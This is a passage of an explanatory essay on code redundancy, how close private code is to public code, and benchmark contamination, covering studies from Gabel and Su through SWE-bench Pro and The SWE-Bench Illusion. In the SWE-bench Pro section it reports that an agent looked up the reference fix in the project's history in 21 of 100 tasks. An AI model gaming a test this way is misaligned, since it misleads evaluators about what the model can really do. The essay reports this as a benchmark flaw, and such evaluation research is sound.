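Developers increasingly train models on the history of a project to teach them how programmers change code, not just what finished code looks like. Exact deduplication removes almost none of the 19-fold repetition that Chopra measured, because no two versions of a file are identical. Applying a standard near-copy filter to all the versions reduced the repetition to about twofold, but he knows of no published training set whose developers did this. StarCoder's developers instead trained it mostly on the changed lines and a few lines around them, to avoid training it to copy the rest of the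 file.

### What a copy rate says about AI programmers

The share of copied files on GitHub does not measure how often a file appeared in a model's training data. A developer who deduplicates strictly may train a model on one copy of a file that exists a million times. Training on project histories may instead include dozens of versions of a file that nobody else ever copied. For closed models, outsiders don't know which is closer to what happened. The raw rates do show that much software repeats earlier software, which is the first step of the case for discounting coding scores, but they are weak evidence of how much repetition the training data contains.

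The copy rate also doesn't measure how repetitive programmers' work is. A programmer can commit a node_modules folder of 40,000 files with one command, and may then spend a month writing the 20 files that make the project different. By file count, that project is more than 99.9% copied. Nobody would pay a person or a coding agent to write those libraries again, so the copies are almost no evidence of how much real work has a close match in public code. The copy rate can also understate repetition. If the same programmer installs the libraries without committing them, the project's copy rate falls to zero, even if the 20 files closely resemble thousands of others.

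Judging those 20 files requires comparing units smaller than a file. Filters that remove whole files also miss smaller copies. After removing near-copy files from his 306 repositories, Chopra found that in the median repository, 4.5% of the remaining source code consisted of passages of at least 128 characters that also appeared in the repository's other files. Counting copies from other repositories would raise that figure. Gabel and Su found in 2010 that most code was redundant in passages of one to seven lines.

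## How much of a new program has been written before?

*A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) begins with a thought experiment. A programmer has the requirements for a new project but a broken keyboard, and can enter code only by pasting pieces of any code ever written. How much of the project can they finish?

The answer depends on the size of the pieces compared, and ranges from almost all of the program for single tokens to none of it for whole programs. Gabel and Su therefore measured redundancy for sequences of several fixed lengths, counted in tokens. They counted a token as redundant if it was part of at least one sequence of the chosen length that also occurred in other software. A project's syntactic redundancy is the share of its tokens that are redundant.

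For example, the statement `total = total + item.price` has seven tokens. Suppose that other software contains `total = total + item.weight` but not this exact statement. If we compare sequences of six tokens, the first six match and only `price` doesn't, so the statement is 86% redundant. If we compare sequences of seven, it is 0% redundant.

Gabel and Su also ran a version that replaced names with numbered placeholders. The statement then matches `sum = sum + parcel.weight` but not `sum = count + parcel.weight`, because a name that repeats in one statement has to repeat in the same places in the other.

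The study used about 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 projects to stand in for all the code ever written. Most of it came from Fedora, a Linux distribution that bundles thousands of programs. The study measured redundancy in full for 30 other active projects. For each of the 6,000, it estimated redundancy from a random sample of about 1,500 tokens, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

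The researchers wanted to know how often programmers independently write the same thing, so they ignored matches between identical files and between files with the same name. They also left out header files and the lines at the top of a file that list the libraries it uses. The results therefore exclude the whole-file copying that DéjàVu counted.

The table gives the redundancy of the median project. The first three columns of figures are for code with its names replaced, and the last is for C with its original names.

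| Length of passage | C | C++ | Java | C, original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about 1 line) | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 63.3% |
| 20 tokens (about 3 lines) | 59.5% | 48.1% | 72.2% | 7.8% |
| 35 tokens (about 5 lines) | 14.8% | 9.8% | 23.0% | 4.1% |
| 77 tokens (about 11 lines) | 4.5% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

A programmer who pasted three-line pieces of existing code and then corrected the names could assemble about 60% of the median C project. Without correcting the names, they could assemble about 8%. For pieces of 77 tokens, the two percentages are almost equal. Gabel and Su think most matches of this length are deliberate copies, which tend to keep their original names.

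Allowing small differences raises the figures a lot. If up to four of the 20 tokens may differ, the median for C rises from 59.5% to 98.5%. But four tokens are a fifth of the passage, and in a three-line passage they may determine what the code does.

Gabel and Su report that code is redundant at lengths of one to seven lines, but seven is a generous upper limit. At about five lines, 85% of the median C project has no match, even with the names replaced.

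Two of the 30 projects, one for linear algebra and one for stitching photographs into panoramas, had unusually little redundancy, at least at some lengths. Gabel and Su suspect that the projects' specialized subjects are the reason. Notepad++, a text editor, had unusually high redundancy because a program had generated over half of its code.

### Why lines repeat and longer passages rarely do

A programming language allows infinitely many statements, but Gabel and Su point out that programmers break long calculations into short ones, so the number of useful statements may be finite. Style conventions and shared libraries further narrow the range of statements programmers write.

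However, the number of possible passages grows so quickly with their length that no collection of code could contain most of the longer ones. Suppose programmers wrote by picking lines at random from the same stock of 1,000. There would be a million possible two-line passages, and a collection of 420 million lines would contain practically all of them. The collection could contain at most 42% of the billion possible three-line passages, and almost none of the 10^15 possible five-line passages. A newly written five-line passage would therefore almost certainly be missing from the collection, even though each of its lines would appear there.

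Certain lines tend to occur together in real programs. For example, a programmer who opens a file usually reads from it next. This is why 10% to 23% of the code in the median project still had a five-line match.

Some kinds of code also repeat much more than others. In *On the Uniqueness of Code Redundancies*, Lin, Ponzanelli and colleagues looked for nine-token sequences that occurred more than once within the same project, in 2,640 Java projects from GitHub. With the names in the code left unchanged, the median redundancy was 97% in import lines, which only name the libraries a file uses. It was 57% in the conditions of "while" loops, which determine when a loop stops and are easy to get wrong. Most repeated sequences occurred only a few times. In one project, at least three quarters of them occurred four times or fewer, while one occurred 743 times.

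### How predictable is code?

Code can be predictable without repeating an earlier passage exactly. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured this with an n-gram model, a simple language model that only counts. To guess the next token, it looks at the last few tokens and checks what followed them in the code it learned from. With three tokens of context, the estimated probability of the next token is:

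p(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = count(a₁a₂a₃a₄) / count(a₁a₂a₃ followed by anything)

After `for(i=0;i<10`, for instance, such a model would expect `;i++){`. Today's coding models make the same kind of guess from far more context.

Hindle and colleagues scored the model by its cross-entropy, the average surprise per token on text it had not learned from:

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | the tokens before aᵢ)

"On the Naturalness of Software" tested how well a language model could predict the next token in English and in Java, measuring the difficulty in bits. A one-bit token is as hard to guess as a coin toss, and a three-bit token is as hard as a choice among eight equally likely options. The study trained the model on 90% of a collection, tested it on the remaining 10%, and averaged ten such splits. On English books and articles, the model needed about ten bits per word without context and just under eight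 with the longest context. On ten Java projects, it needed three to four bits per token, and under two in some cases. The paper calls this property the "naturalness" of software. People could write endlessly varied programs, but the ones they write are mostly simple and repetitive, much like everyday speech.

The model did worse whenever Hindle and colleagues trained it on one Java project and tested it on another. Much of what makes code predictable is therefore specific to a project, such as its names and its usual ways of doing things. Adding the model's predictions to the suggestions in Eclipse, a code editor, still saved 27% to 61% more keystrokes than Eclipse's suggestions alone, depending on how many suggestions the editor displayed.

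One objection is that Java is predictable because its grammar demands so many brackets and semicolons. Rahman (2018), in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, found that punctuation, keywords and operators make up 59% of the tokens in a large sample of Java code. Rahman removed these from the Java, and very common words such as "the" from the English text. English needed 1.7 to 2.9 times as many bits as Java before the removal, depending on the length of the context, and 1.0 to 1.5 times as many afterwards. The published version, *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019), concludes that code is only slightly more predictable than English. It also reports that English posts about programming on Stack Overflow were about as predictable as code. Calls to Java's standard library stayed very predictable across projects, since any program opens and closes a file in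 the same way.

In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu tested whether grammar explains why Java is more repetitive than English. They compared the two after removing the words and symbols that mainly serve grammar, and again after adding each sentence's or statement's grammatical structure to the text. Java remained significantly more repetitive both times. Legal and technical English and essays by people learning English were repetitive in a similar way to code. The researchers suggest that people fall back on familiar forms when writing is difficult or misunderstanding would have serious consequences, though they say their evidence does not prove it.

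Grammar therefore explains a large part of the original gap, and researchers disagree about how much remains. The share of tokens an AI model predicts correctly is a poor measure of its programming ability because many of those tokens are brackets. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench avoid this problem by running the code.

### How much of a change already exists?

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs, and SWE-bench tests agents on such changes. Programs that repair bugs automatically, such as GenProg, have long relied on the idea that a project already contains most of what a fix needs. *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis* (Barr, Brun and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea. The hypothesis is that changes contain pieces of code that already exist in the project, and that these pieces can be found efficiently.

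They took 15,723 commits from 12 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. For each commit, they collected the lines it added or modified, stripped out comments, spacing and punctuation, and searched for exact copies of each line in the version of the project just before the change. They call the share of lines with a copy the commit's graftability:

graftability = lines of the commit found in the existing code / all lines of the commit

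On average, 43% of a commit's lines already existed. About 10% of the commits consisted entirely of existing lines, and 16% contained none. This share hardly depended on whether the commit fixed a bug or added a feature, and commit size explained only 4% of the variation. Most of the matching pieces were single lines.

The other 11 projects supplied only 9% of the lines in the average commit. A coding agent can read the project it is working on, even if that project is private or was not in its training data. High graftability is therefore better evidence of what an agent can look up than of what it has memorized. The 9% is more relevant to training data, but 11 projects are a tiny sample of public code, and a search of all of GitHub would find more.

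Barr and colleagues also summarize a 2013 study by Nguyen and others, who compared the grammatical structure of changes in 2,841 open-source projects. A typical one-line change had a 72% chance of having occurred before, but for changes of six lines or more the chance was usually below 10%. Changes thus follow the same pattern as whole programs. According to *Ammonia* (2020), the same study found that bug fixes repeat more across projects than within one. This is compatible with the 9% because Nguyen's team compared structure, while Barr and colleagues required the same names. Different projects can need the same kind of fix while sharing few exact lines.

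*The Uniqueness of Changes* (Ray, Nagappan and colleagues, 2015) applied a much stricter test to more than 17 million changed lines in two Microsoft projects and Linux. A changed line counted as non-unique if somebody had made the same kind of edit to a line with the same structure elsewhere in the project's history. The line also had to lie within a matching stretch of at least 50 tokens, or seven to eight lines, though names could differ. By this measure, 75% and 83% of the changed lines in the Microsoft projects were unique, and 87% in Linux.

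These results are compatible with the 43%, because a lone line that already exists anywhere in the project counts as graftable but fails the stricter test. The unique share also depends on the threshold. In Linux, it was 71% with a minimum of 10 tokens and 94% with a minimum of 100. A typical repeated change occurred three or four times within about two months, and most of these patterns came from a single developer. That looks more like one person making the same edit in several places than like a shared stock of standard changes.

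### Do familiar parts make a task easy?

Gabel and Su discuss a possible "singularity" in software engineering, when all necessary software exists. They call this somewhat absurd if taken literally, because new requirements will keep arising, but more realistic for small pieces of code. According to *On the Lexical Distinguishability of Source Code* (2015), once every small fragment exists, many programming tasks would become a matter of finding the right code.

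This skips the work of choosing and arranging the fragments. An online shop might contain these two lines:

```python
save_order(order)
send_confirmation(order)
```

If a program sends an order confirmation before saving the order, and saving then fails, the customer has a receipt for an order that doesn't exist. Saving the order first avoids this problem. Both versions consist of the same two lines, so a measure that checks lines one at a time gives them the same score.

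In *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?*, Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus (2014) treat which pieces of code are available and how to combine them as separate problems. They studied 7,076 commits that added code to six Java projects. In 31% to 52% of the commits, depending on the project, every added token had appeared earlier in the project's history. Every added line had appeared earlier in only 3% to 17%. Existing lines are therefore easier to assemble into a change than existing tokens, but they are enough to build fewer changes.

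Even with whole lines, the number of combinations is enormous. The history of log4j, a library that programs use to record what they do, contained 43,313 different lines. There are about 10^23 ways to write five of them in a row, and nearly all of these are nonsense that has to be ruled out. In their earlier experiments, Barr and colleagues let GenProg recombine parts of lines as well as whole lines on hundreds of fairly small programs with bugs, and the search almost always stalled because there were too many possibilities.

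The best evidence in these studies is mixed on whether people find familiar changes easier. Ray and colleagues counted the bug fixes that followed each change to a file. At Microsoft, changes made up mostly of non-unique lines had about half as many later fixes as other changes. In Linux the difference was small, and with one setting it disappeared. Even the Microsoft result doesn't show that familiarity prevented bugs, because programmers may repeat edits mainly in simple parts of a program.

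A low redundancy score also doesn't show that a program is new in a way that would make it hard for a model. Two companies could independently write programs for booking appointments that have the same design but share almost no 77-token passages.

### What do these studies say about nearness to training data?

Almost every line of code, taken alone, is similar to a line in other code. This is true of benchmark tasks and probably of most ordinary work. The familiar shares *p* and *q* in the first section's formula would then both be close to 100%, so single-line matches are no reason to discount a score.

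Longer matches that keep the original names are more informative. Only 4% of the median C project had a match of 35 tokens in other software, and much of that was probably deliberate copying. If a gold patch shares such a passage with the training data, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence unless a tool generated the code or the passage is a standard formula. The fix itself may be in the training data, or the benchmark's project may have borrowed code from another.

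These percentages may be too low for today's models, because there is now much more public code. Gabel and Su searched about 2.8 billion tokens, estimated from the average number of tokens per line. StarCoder's training data had roughly 90 times as many, although its tokens are often shorter than a whole name. To test whether a larger collection would change their results, Gabel and Su compared one game, FreeCol, with samples that grew from about 1,000 files to 600,000. Its redundancy rose quickly at first but levelled off before they had used half the files. This test covered only one project and used 20-token passages with the names replaced. Longer passages and passages with exact names match much more rarely, so their redundancy could keep rising as the collection grows.

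The closest study to a repeat appears to be that of Lin and colleagues, who used more recent code but searched for matches only within each project. Neither study covers Python, the language of SWE-bench. The studies of changes were similarly limited, since Barr and colleagues compared each project with only 11 others and Ray and colleagues with none. To estimate *p* and *q*, researchers would need to search one large training collection for both the gold patches of a benchmark and recent changes from private projects, and report the results at several passage lengths.

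## How close is private company software to public code?

The formula in the first section uses *q*, the share of real work that has a close match in the training data. To measure *q*, researchers would have to search a model's training data for companies' private code, and outsiders rarely have access to either. Some evidence comes from counting how much code is repeated inside companies and how much public code their products contain. The rest comes from giving models tasks from private code. If those tasks are typical of real work, a model's success rate on them estimates its success rate on real work without *q*.

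### Code that companies repeat

Researchers measured repetition in company software long before GitHub existed. *On Finding Duplication and Near-Duplication in Large Software Systems* (Baker, 1995) introduced dup, a program that finds type 1 clones and those type 2 clones whose names and values changed consistently. Baker, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, ran dup on millions of lines from two large systems. Later researchers usually quote the result as 13% to 20% duplicated code.

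In *A Language Independent Approach for Detecting Duplicated Code*, Ducasse, Rieger and Demeyer (1999) compared code without analyzing its grammar, so that one tool could handle many programming languages. Duplicates made up 59% of their most repetitive example, a payroll system of about 40,000 lines of COBOL, an old language that many businesses still use.

Some of that is due to the language. *Clone Evolution Revisited* (2010) tracked identical passages in COBOL systems over time and ignored any shorter than 100 tokens. A minimum of 50 had produced too many false matches, because COBOL programs contain long repeated sequences that programmers can't avoid.

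These rates measure how much code a company repeats within its own software, not how much of it resembles public training data. A payroll system might contain the same overtime rule in 30 places even if that rule appears nowhere on GitHub. A startup's app might repeat nothing internally and still look like thousands of public apps. A high internal clone rate therefore isn't evidence of a high *q*. Internal clones may still help a coding agent, which can look up existing copies when it writes or changes one.

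### Public code inside commercial products

Companies also build their products on open-source software, which is public code that others may reuse under a licence. Synopsys, whose auditing business is now called Black Duck, reported in 2024 that 96% of 1,067 commercial codebases contained open-source code, and that 77% of all the code came from open source. The vendor sells tools for managing open source, and its figures cover only audited companies, often audited because of a planned acquisition.

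Even if the 77% held for all companies, it would not be an estimate of *q*, because it includes library code that the companies didn't write, like the contents of a committed node_modules folder. It does suggest that the code companies write themselves often calls public libraries. A model that has learned those libraries can therefore interpret part of a private program that was not in its training data.

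### Predicting the next token in Microsoft's code

Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of a model's performance on public and private code in *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*. They took C# and C++ functions from Microsoft's largest codebases and checked by hand that none of the files were open source. For comparison, they took functions from the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects in each language.

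In the simplest test, the model was given a function up to a random point and had to produce the next token exactly. In another, it had to produce the whole next line. Each group had 10,000 functions. The table gives the results for Code-Davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex trained on public code.

| | Public code | Microsoft's private code |
|---|---|---|
| C#, next token | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| C++, next token | 71.9% | 64.4% |
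| C#, next line | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| C++, next line | 33.5% | 21.6% |

The model did equally well on public and private C#, but clearly worse on private C++ than on public C++. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to names. The model's accuracy on names fell from 59% in public C++ to 46% in private C++, while its accuracy on other tokens, such as operators and keywords, fell from 80% to 74%. Names in Microsoft's C++ were also longer. The researchers could not say why Microsoft's C++ was so different, but suggest that company habits, project practices or the age of the code may be responsible.

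Another of their experiments roughly measures how similar private code is to public code. To help the model summarize a private function, a search program fetched the most similar functions from a pool of public and private examples. It ranked them by shared words, with rare words counting for more. In C#, private examples made up 16% of the pool and 21% of the program's picks, so they came up only slightly more often than by chance. In C++, they made up 4% of the pool and 33% of the picks. Microsoft's C# was about as close to public C# as to other Microsoft C#, but its C++ was much closer to other Microsoft C++ than to public C++.

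So a single company can have some software that closely resembles public code and some that doesn't. But the size of the C++ drop is weak evidence about today's coding agents, because Codex had to guess a name from the function's opening lines, while an agent can search the project for it. The agent still has to work out what the name refers to, which this test didn't measure.

### Finding security flaws

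Private code can also be harder to judge. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by giving them source files with a known security flaw and asking which functions needed fixing. The test used 100 flaws from public Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program of 1.7 million lines. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Teamscale.

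A model counted as finding a flaw if it named at least one function that the programmers changed in their fix. On average, the models found 67% of the public flaws and 45% of Teamscale's. Precision, the share of a model's reported flaws that matched the fix, fell from 56% to 34%. All five models did worse on Teamscale, although the difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro could be due to chance.

Dozono and colleagues attribute the gap to contamination. A flaw in public software usually gets an entry in a public catalogue, and often blog posts and a published fix, so the models may have read about it. But the two sets also contain different kinds of flaws. The researchers sorted them into access control and injection. All 46 public access control flaws are of one textbook type, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening a file outside the permitted folder. Teamscale's 25 have no such specific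 label and may be more varied. Scores fell further for access control than for injection, where GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale's ten flaws than on the public ones.

The researchers also checked for contamination by splitting the public flaws by date. If the models relied on memory, they should do worse on flaws that became public after their training cutoff. All five had a lower combined score on the 19 flaws published from 2023 onward than on the 81 older ones, but the drop was statistically significant for only two models, and only on some measures. The split was too early to be a good test, because 18 of the 19 later flaws date from 2023 and every model had a training cutoff of October 2023 or later.

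### SWE-bench Pro's private tasks

Unlike those two studies, SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, tests agents on whole programming tasks. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, built it. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in about four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The benchmark has 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects, 276 private tasks from 18 companies' codebases, and 858 unreleased tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Some of the private code came from companies Scale had acquired or startups its employees had founded, and Scale bought the rest. It publishes scores on the private tasks but not the tasks themselves.

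The first two rows of the table below come from Scale AI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). In the newer rows, the public scores come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, and the private scores from Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026). Morph, which sells AI coding services, copied the private scores from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop in points |
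|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All six models did worse on the private tasks. There are only 276 of these tasks, which gives a private score a margin of error of about five points, so chance could explain the drops for the two Claude models but probably not for the other four. The true margin is likely larger, because this estimate treats the tasks as independent, and tasks from the same codebase tend to be hard or easy together.

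Morph's page also lists much larger drops, such as 42.7% to 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, but these almost certainly compare different kinds of run. Most scores on the current public leaderboard come from runs with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. The private score appears to come from the older setup, which limited each attempt to 50 steps and two dollars. Deng and colleagues reported 17.6% for Sonnet 4 on the public tasks under those limits in 2025. The drop from 17.6% to 9.1% is 8.5 points, which is in line with the table.

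The best private score also rose, from 17.8% in September 2025 to 51.5% a year later. The tasks were the same, and their code was not on the internet for newer models to learn from. Larger budgets explain some of the rise, since they alone seem to have more than doubled Sonnet 4's public score. But if progress on public benchmarks came mostly from memorizing public fixes, we would expect little rise in the private scores.

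Keeping code private doesn't prevent every leak. According to a bug report described by Morph, SWE-bench Pro's test environments included each project's full history, where an agent could look up the fix. The person who filed the report found that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in 21 of 100 tasks. The report concerns mini-swe-agent, the software that ran the four newer models in the table. Scale hasn't disclosed whether those runs used the corrected version, so the scores in both columns may be too high.

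### Real-SWE

The strongest current models have no score on SWE-bench Pro's private tasks, but some appear in a newer and much smaller test. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on private codebases that Specific Labs licensed from other businesses, including those of an events app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. Eight models each attempted ten tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 33.8%, and the lowest score was 16.2%.

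In one task, a billing program has stopped charging tax on invoices. Some of the businesses that use it set their own tax rate, others rely on an outside service that calculates tax from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Some customers are exempt regardless. The agent has to apply these rules, send each sale to the right account with the tax service, and report any address the service rejects, without delaying the invoice. It also has to file the sale once the customer pays.

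Most of the program's parts are public. It uses TaxJar as its tax service and NestJS, a common toolkit for building web services. The task is new because this company combines these familiar parts in its own way, and the difficulty is finding out how.

Fable 5.1 also solved 99.1% of the tasks in a revised public version of SWE-bench Pro, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. It used the same agent software, Claude Code, in both tests. Real-SWE has no matching set of public tasks, so the 60-point difference doesn't measure the effect of private code alone. With only ten tasks, a few unusually hard ones could also lower every model's score a lot. The eight attempts show how consistently a model solves the same task, but they don't add to the number of tasks. Still, solving 99% of the public tasks doesn't imply near-perfect performance on company work.

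### Why might agents do worse on private code?

One explanation for these gaps is that models have learned from public code and not from private code. But Scale took its public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence, because it expected AI developers to leave such code out of their training data. If they did, the models had seen neither set of tasks, and the drop must have another cause. Otherwise, the public scores may be inflated. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater complexity of company code, while Scale, in its announcement, treats it as a sign that models generalize poorly to code they have not seen.

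Private tasks may also come from harder projects. On some of SWE-bench Pro's projects, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others the best models solved more than half. The private tasks average only about 15 per codebase, so a few difficult codebases could explain much of the gap. Agents' results also vary widely between public projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests wait for a decision. These differences were larger for agents than for human contributors.

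Company codebases can also be very large. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses 800 code-review tasks from two private repositories that average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects in the same benchmark. An agent has more places to look in a larger codebase, whether or not the code resembles anything in its training data.

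Missing information can lower scores more than the private tasks did. SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions include a list of requirements and the names that the tests use. When Deng and colleagues removed these, leaving only the problem statement, GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They think many of the rejected solutions were reasonable but did not match what the tests checked for. Specific Labs describes its instructions as slightly underspecified, although it says agents can find whatever is missing in the code and the surrounding tools. Some of Real-SWE's failures may therefore come from agents guessing wrongly what a company wants. Human programmers have to make such guesses too, but they can ask a colleague.

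Broken tasks could also affect the comparison. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, but it audited only the public set. If a larger share of the private tasks is broken, scores on the private set are too low for reasons unrelated to the models.

Scale could separate some of these explanations by running the same models on the 858 tasks it has held back, which resemble the public tasks but come from different open-source projects. If the models scored as low on them as on the private tasks, ordinary differences between projects would be enough to explain the drop. If they scored as well as they did on the public tasks, the cause would more likely be something particular to private code, such as its unfamiliarity or complexity. Scale is saving these tasks to check later whether models have become too specialized in the public ones, and does not plan to put the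 results on its public leaderboards.

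## How close are coding benchmarks to the training data?

Researchers have tried to find out how close coding benchmarks are to the training data by searching that data for a benchmark's tasks, by asking models about details that only someone who had seen a task would know, or by checking whether the tasks and solutions are online, where a model's developer could have collected them.

Searching the training data for benchmark code gives the firmest evidence, because the researcher can point to the matching file. But it requires open training data, and a match does not show that the model learned much from that one file among millions. Testing whether a model can recall benchmark solutions also works on closed models, and a model that recites a long reference fix has almost certainly seen it. Weaker signs of recall are ambiguous, since a model that knows a project well can guess a lot about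 a bug in it. A model that recites nothing may still have learned the solution's logic. Public availability of the tasks is the weakest evidence, because it only shows that a developer could have trained on them.

### Searching open training data

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched the training data of the open model StarCoder for tasks from 83 benchmarks. The study used MinHash to compare about 109,000 tasks with 46 million files of Python, Java, C and C++, and flagged pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7 on two-token sequences. Two programmers then examined each of the roughly 6,700 flagged pairs. They judged 1,950 to be real duplicates and the other 71% to be false matches.

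On average, 4.8% of the tasks in a Python benchmark had a duplicate in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages weight every benchmark equally, whether it has 40 tasks or 10,000. The Python average would be about 2% without QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs with one faulty line each. All 40 were in the training data because somebody had uploaded the benchmark to GitHub. The published rate of 10.8% for APPS, a large set of programming puzzles, seems to be an error, since 108 of its 10,000 tasks is 1.1%.

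SWE-bench overlapped with StarCoder's training data more than most benchmarks did, at 8.7% of its tasks and 10.6% of those in SWE-bench Verified (53 of 500). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the GitHub issues in that data, so the matching text may often be the description of the bug and not the fix. StarCoder's code dates from 2022 or earlier, before SWE-bench existed, so the overlap arose without anyone copying the benchmark. Models trained later have probably seen more of the benchmark.

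The low rates may also understate the overlap even for StarCoder. The search compared tasks with whole files by Jaccard similarity, so it would have missed a ten-line solution pasted into a 300-line file. StarCoder's developers had also removed matches with MBPP and with HumanEval, a similar set of Python exercises, before training. The rates of 0.4% and 1.8% for these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about models whose developers did not do this.

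The result is very different if researchers count projects instead of tasks. Ramos, Mamede and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, looked for the projects behind SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, in The Stack, the collection from which StarCoder's code came. The Stack contained 83% to 92% of the projects, depending on its version. It may not contain the fixes, because it may hold a file as it stood before the fix. But a model trained on The Stack has been trained on some version of most of the code it has to repair in SWE-bench.

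### How similar is similar enough?

A search for near copies misses tasks that ask for the same thing in other words, such as two differently worded requests for the largest number in a list. TRACER, the detector by Di and colleagues, compares task descriptions and sorts each pair into one of four categories.

- A training task that asks for the largest number in an array is "functionally identical".
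- One that asks for the largest number and its position is "nearly identical".
- "Shared logic" covers different problems with the same method. One example pairs a benchmark task that asks for the longest string, with ties broken alphabetically, with a training task that only asks for the longest string.
- Everything else is "unrelated".

TRACER first uses a language model to rewrite all the descriptions in the same plain style, then compares their embeddings. It accepts pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 as identical, discards those at 0.6 or below, and uses a language model to classify the rest. Finally, it drops tasks that a single built-in function can do, such as finding the length of a list, because these are common in tutorials.

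The researchers tested TRACER on 540 hand-labelled pairs drawn from three benchmarks of short programming tasks and three datasets for fine-tuning models on coding instructions. With GPT-5 as the judge, TRACER reached an F1 score of 0.91. The researchers had labelled 5.4% of the pairs as functionally identical, 20.0% as nearly identical, 23.7% as sharing logic and 50.9% as unrelated.

The share of pairs that count as contaminated depends heavily on the definition. It is about 5% if only identical tasks count, 25% if near-identical tasks count too, and 49% if shared logic is enough. These are not contamination rates for the benchmarks, because the researchers drew the pairs only from those whose embeddings were already similar. The familiar share *p* in the first section's formula also depends on how contamination is defined.

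Di and colleagues counted all three categories as contamination when they compared TRACER with older detectors. One older detector, which also used GPT-5, found only 17% of the contaminated pairs but raised no false alarms, probably because it applied a narrower definition. There is a case for the narrower definition, because people learn to program by solving problems and reusing the methods, and a model that has learned to find the longest string in a list should be able to use that in a new task. If shared logic counts as contamination, it is hard to say what a model could legitimately learn.

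### Can models recall the tasks?

Researchers can test recall by measuring a model's confidence, since a model should assign higher probability to text it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 1,300 benchmark items, half of which were in StarCoder's training data. Only 40% to 50% of the items that StarCoder rated most probable had been in the data, no better than picking at random.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) instead gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked them to name a file that the fix would change. The models could not see the project's code or a list of its files. The table gives the share of correct answers for OpenAI's o3, which did best on SWE-bench Verified, and the average for all ten models, calculated from the paper's chart.

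| Source of the issues | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 50% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on the other projects, but the chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

About a quarter of the issues mentioned the right file. Leaving these out lowered o3's score to 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects, so the gap remained. Naming the right file half the time is not suspicious in itself, because a model that has learned the pandas library can roughly locate its code for reading spreadsheets, but the extra 17 points on SWE-bench Verified need explaining.

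Liang and colleagues see evidence that models remember individual tasks and that they know SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well. The averages support only the first claim, since the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects. Some of the drop on newer issues may come from files that developers added or moved after a model's training cutoff, rather than from memorized tasks.

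The researchers also tested whether models reproduce exact code. They took a file, deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, and had models write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 35% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's functions matched the human version, compared with 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other projects. Most of this overlap probably comes from memory of the project rather than of the fix, because a fix often changes only a few lines of a function. The Claude models' functions were only a few percentage points closer to the repaired version than to the faulty one.

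In one test, eight models received only the lines just before an edit, with no description of the bug. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and the lowest share among the eight models was 11.7%. But some edits are a single line that anyone might guess, and the researchers did not run this test on other tasks, so it is unclear how many matches would occur by chance.

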